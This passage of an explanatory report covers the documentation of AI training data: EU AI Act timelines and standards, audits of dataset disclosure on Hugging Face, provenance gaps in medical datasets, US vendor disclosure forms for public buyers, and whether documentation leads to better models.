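- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as decisions on public benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already come under EU safety law;
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the rules began to apply.

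The delay is partly because European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the detailed technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that they had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Developers therefore have no finished European standard for how thoroughly to check administrative records.

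The 2026 amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A European benefits agency could use this exception to run the tests that the UK's DWP could not, though it would still need enough claimants to have provided the data.

The rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, began to apply in August 2025 and require providers to publish a summary of their training content. According to the official notice in Sidley's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections. A reader might learn that the training data included a large archive of government documents, but not which documents were out of date.

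### How much developers disclose

Where documentation is voluntary, much of it is missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and found that only 7.1 per cent named their training datasets in the metadata. Of the 3,338 datasets in its main sample, 96.5 per cent had no licence file, although about two thirds had a general description.

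Another audit, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), found a higher rate, with dataset information in 39 per cent of about 98,000 AI bills of materials, which are structured lists of what went into a model. The share was 65 per cent for models that cited a research paper and 35 per cent for the others. The two audits covered different models and checked different places for dataset information, so the higher figure does not show that disclosure improved.

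Popular datasets have much better documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang and Liang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on the same site. Dataset authors had completed every suggested section for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but only 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or authors may write more once people start asking questions.

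Documentation for medical and justice datasets has gaps too. *VIDS* (2026) gave four widely used medical image collections an average score of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. The paper promotes its own standard, so the low score partly reflects its criteria, but three of the four collections had no record of who made each annotation. *AI Data Development* (2025) found no separate data dictionary for MIMIC-IV, a successor to the hospital records in which Nestor and colleagues measured the effect of a new recording system. It also found only minimal notes on how a dataset on reoffending was prepared.

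Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of permissions by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, which estimated that websites' terms of service restrict the crawling of 45 per cent of C4, a widely used collection of web text. Terms can change after a developer copies a page, just as definitions can change after an official makes an entry, so a useful record includes the terms that applied on the day of collection.

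Most of these audits check only whether a field has been filled in. They can show that a developer failed to name a dataset, but not whether the existing descriptions are true.

### What vendors tell public buyers

Public bodies that buy an AI system depend on the vendor to describe the training data. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created a 23-question form for vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

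Of the 39 forms, 22 received the lowest of three scores for their answers about training data, such as "tens of thousands of images". Another ten identified the type of data but usually not where it came from or whom it covered. One vendor had trained a permit-review tool on old project files from municipal permitting departments but did not name the municipalities, so a city that bought the tool could not tell whether their building rules were similar to its own. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure without a number.

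The interviews suggest that this is partly because some vendors treat the completed forms, which the coalition publishes in a searchable registry, as advertising. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worry about revealing secrets to competitors, and some officials told the researchers that they did not want technical detail. The coalition's review mainly checks that the form is complete. Vendors fill in the form, benefit from a good impression and face little checking, much like the teachers in Madhya Pradesh.

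The sample is small, and the researchers volunteered in the coalition. They still conclude that the forms cannot serve as assessments on their own, and suggest using them to start a conversation. In one case, a vendor gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to trap it. A buyer could go further and make proper answers about training data a condition of the contract.

### Whether documentation changes anything

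There is little evidence that documentation leads developers to make better choices. *Right the docs* (2023) argues that documentation can help people detect some forms of bias but is not enough to address it. The paper cites interviews and other research at Microsoft by Heger and colleagues, who found that documentation practices were "largely ad-hoc and myopic in nature" and did not meet many of practitioners' needs.

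The design of a form affects what people write on it. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread those questions among the other sections. This shows how to get more answers, but not whether the answers help readers build better models.

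To test this, researchers could give two groups of developers the same exam file and ask them to build a model that finds pupils who need help. Only one group would also receive the provenance record above. The researchers could then count how many developers in each group questioned the marks or asked for the retest, and compare the models' predictions with the retest results.

A developer cannot use a provenance record to repair a false entry, even after reading every field. If the retest measured what pupils knew, at most 39 per cent of the mathematics answers recorded as correct in the official data were really correct (25.1 ÷ 64). The record can include a warning about this, but it cannot show which answers are false.

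A record also leaves out whatever its author did not know. Nobody could have recorded that 15,841 COVID-19 tests were missing until someone noticed that the spreadsheet had run out of rows, but counting the rows before and after each transfer would have revealed the loss.

The person documenting the data may also have a reason to leave something out. A head teacher asked what staff gain from high marks would probably write "nothing", perhaps sincerely. An inspectorate or statistical office would be a better choice to fill in that field, ideally after retesting some of the pupils.
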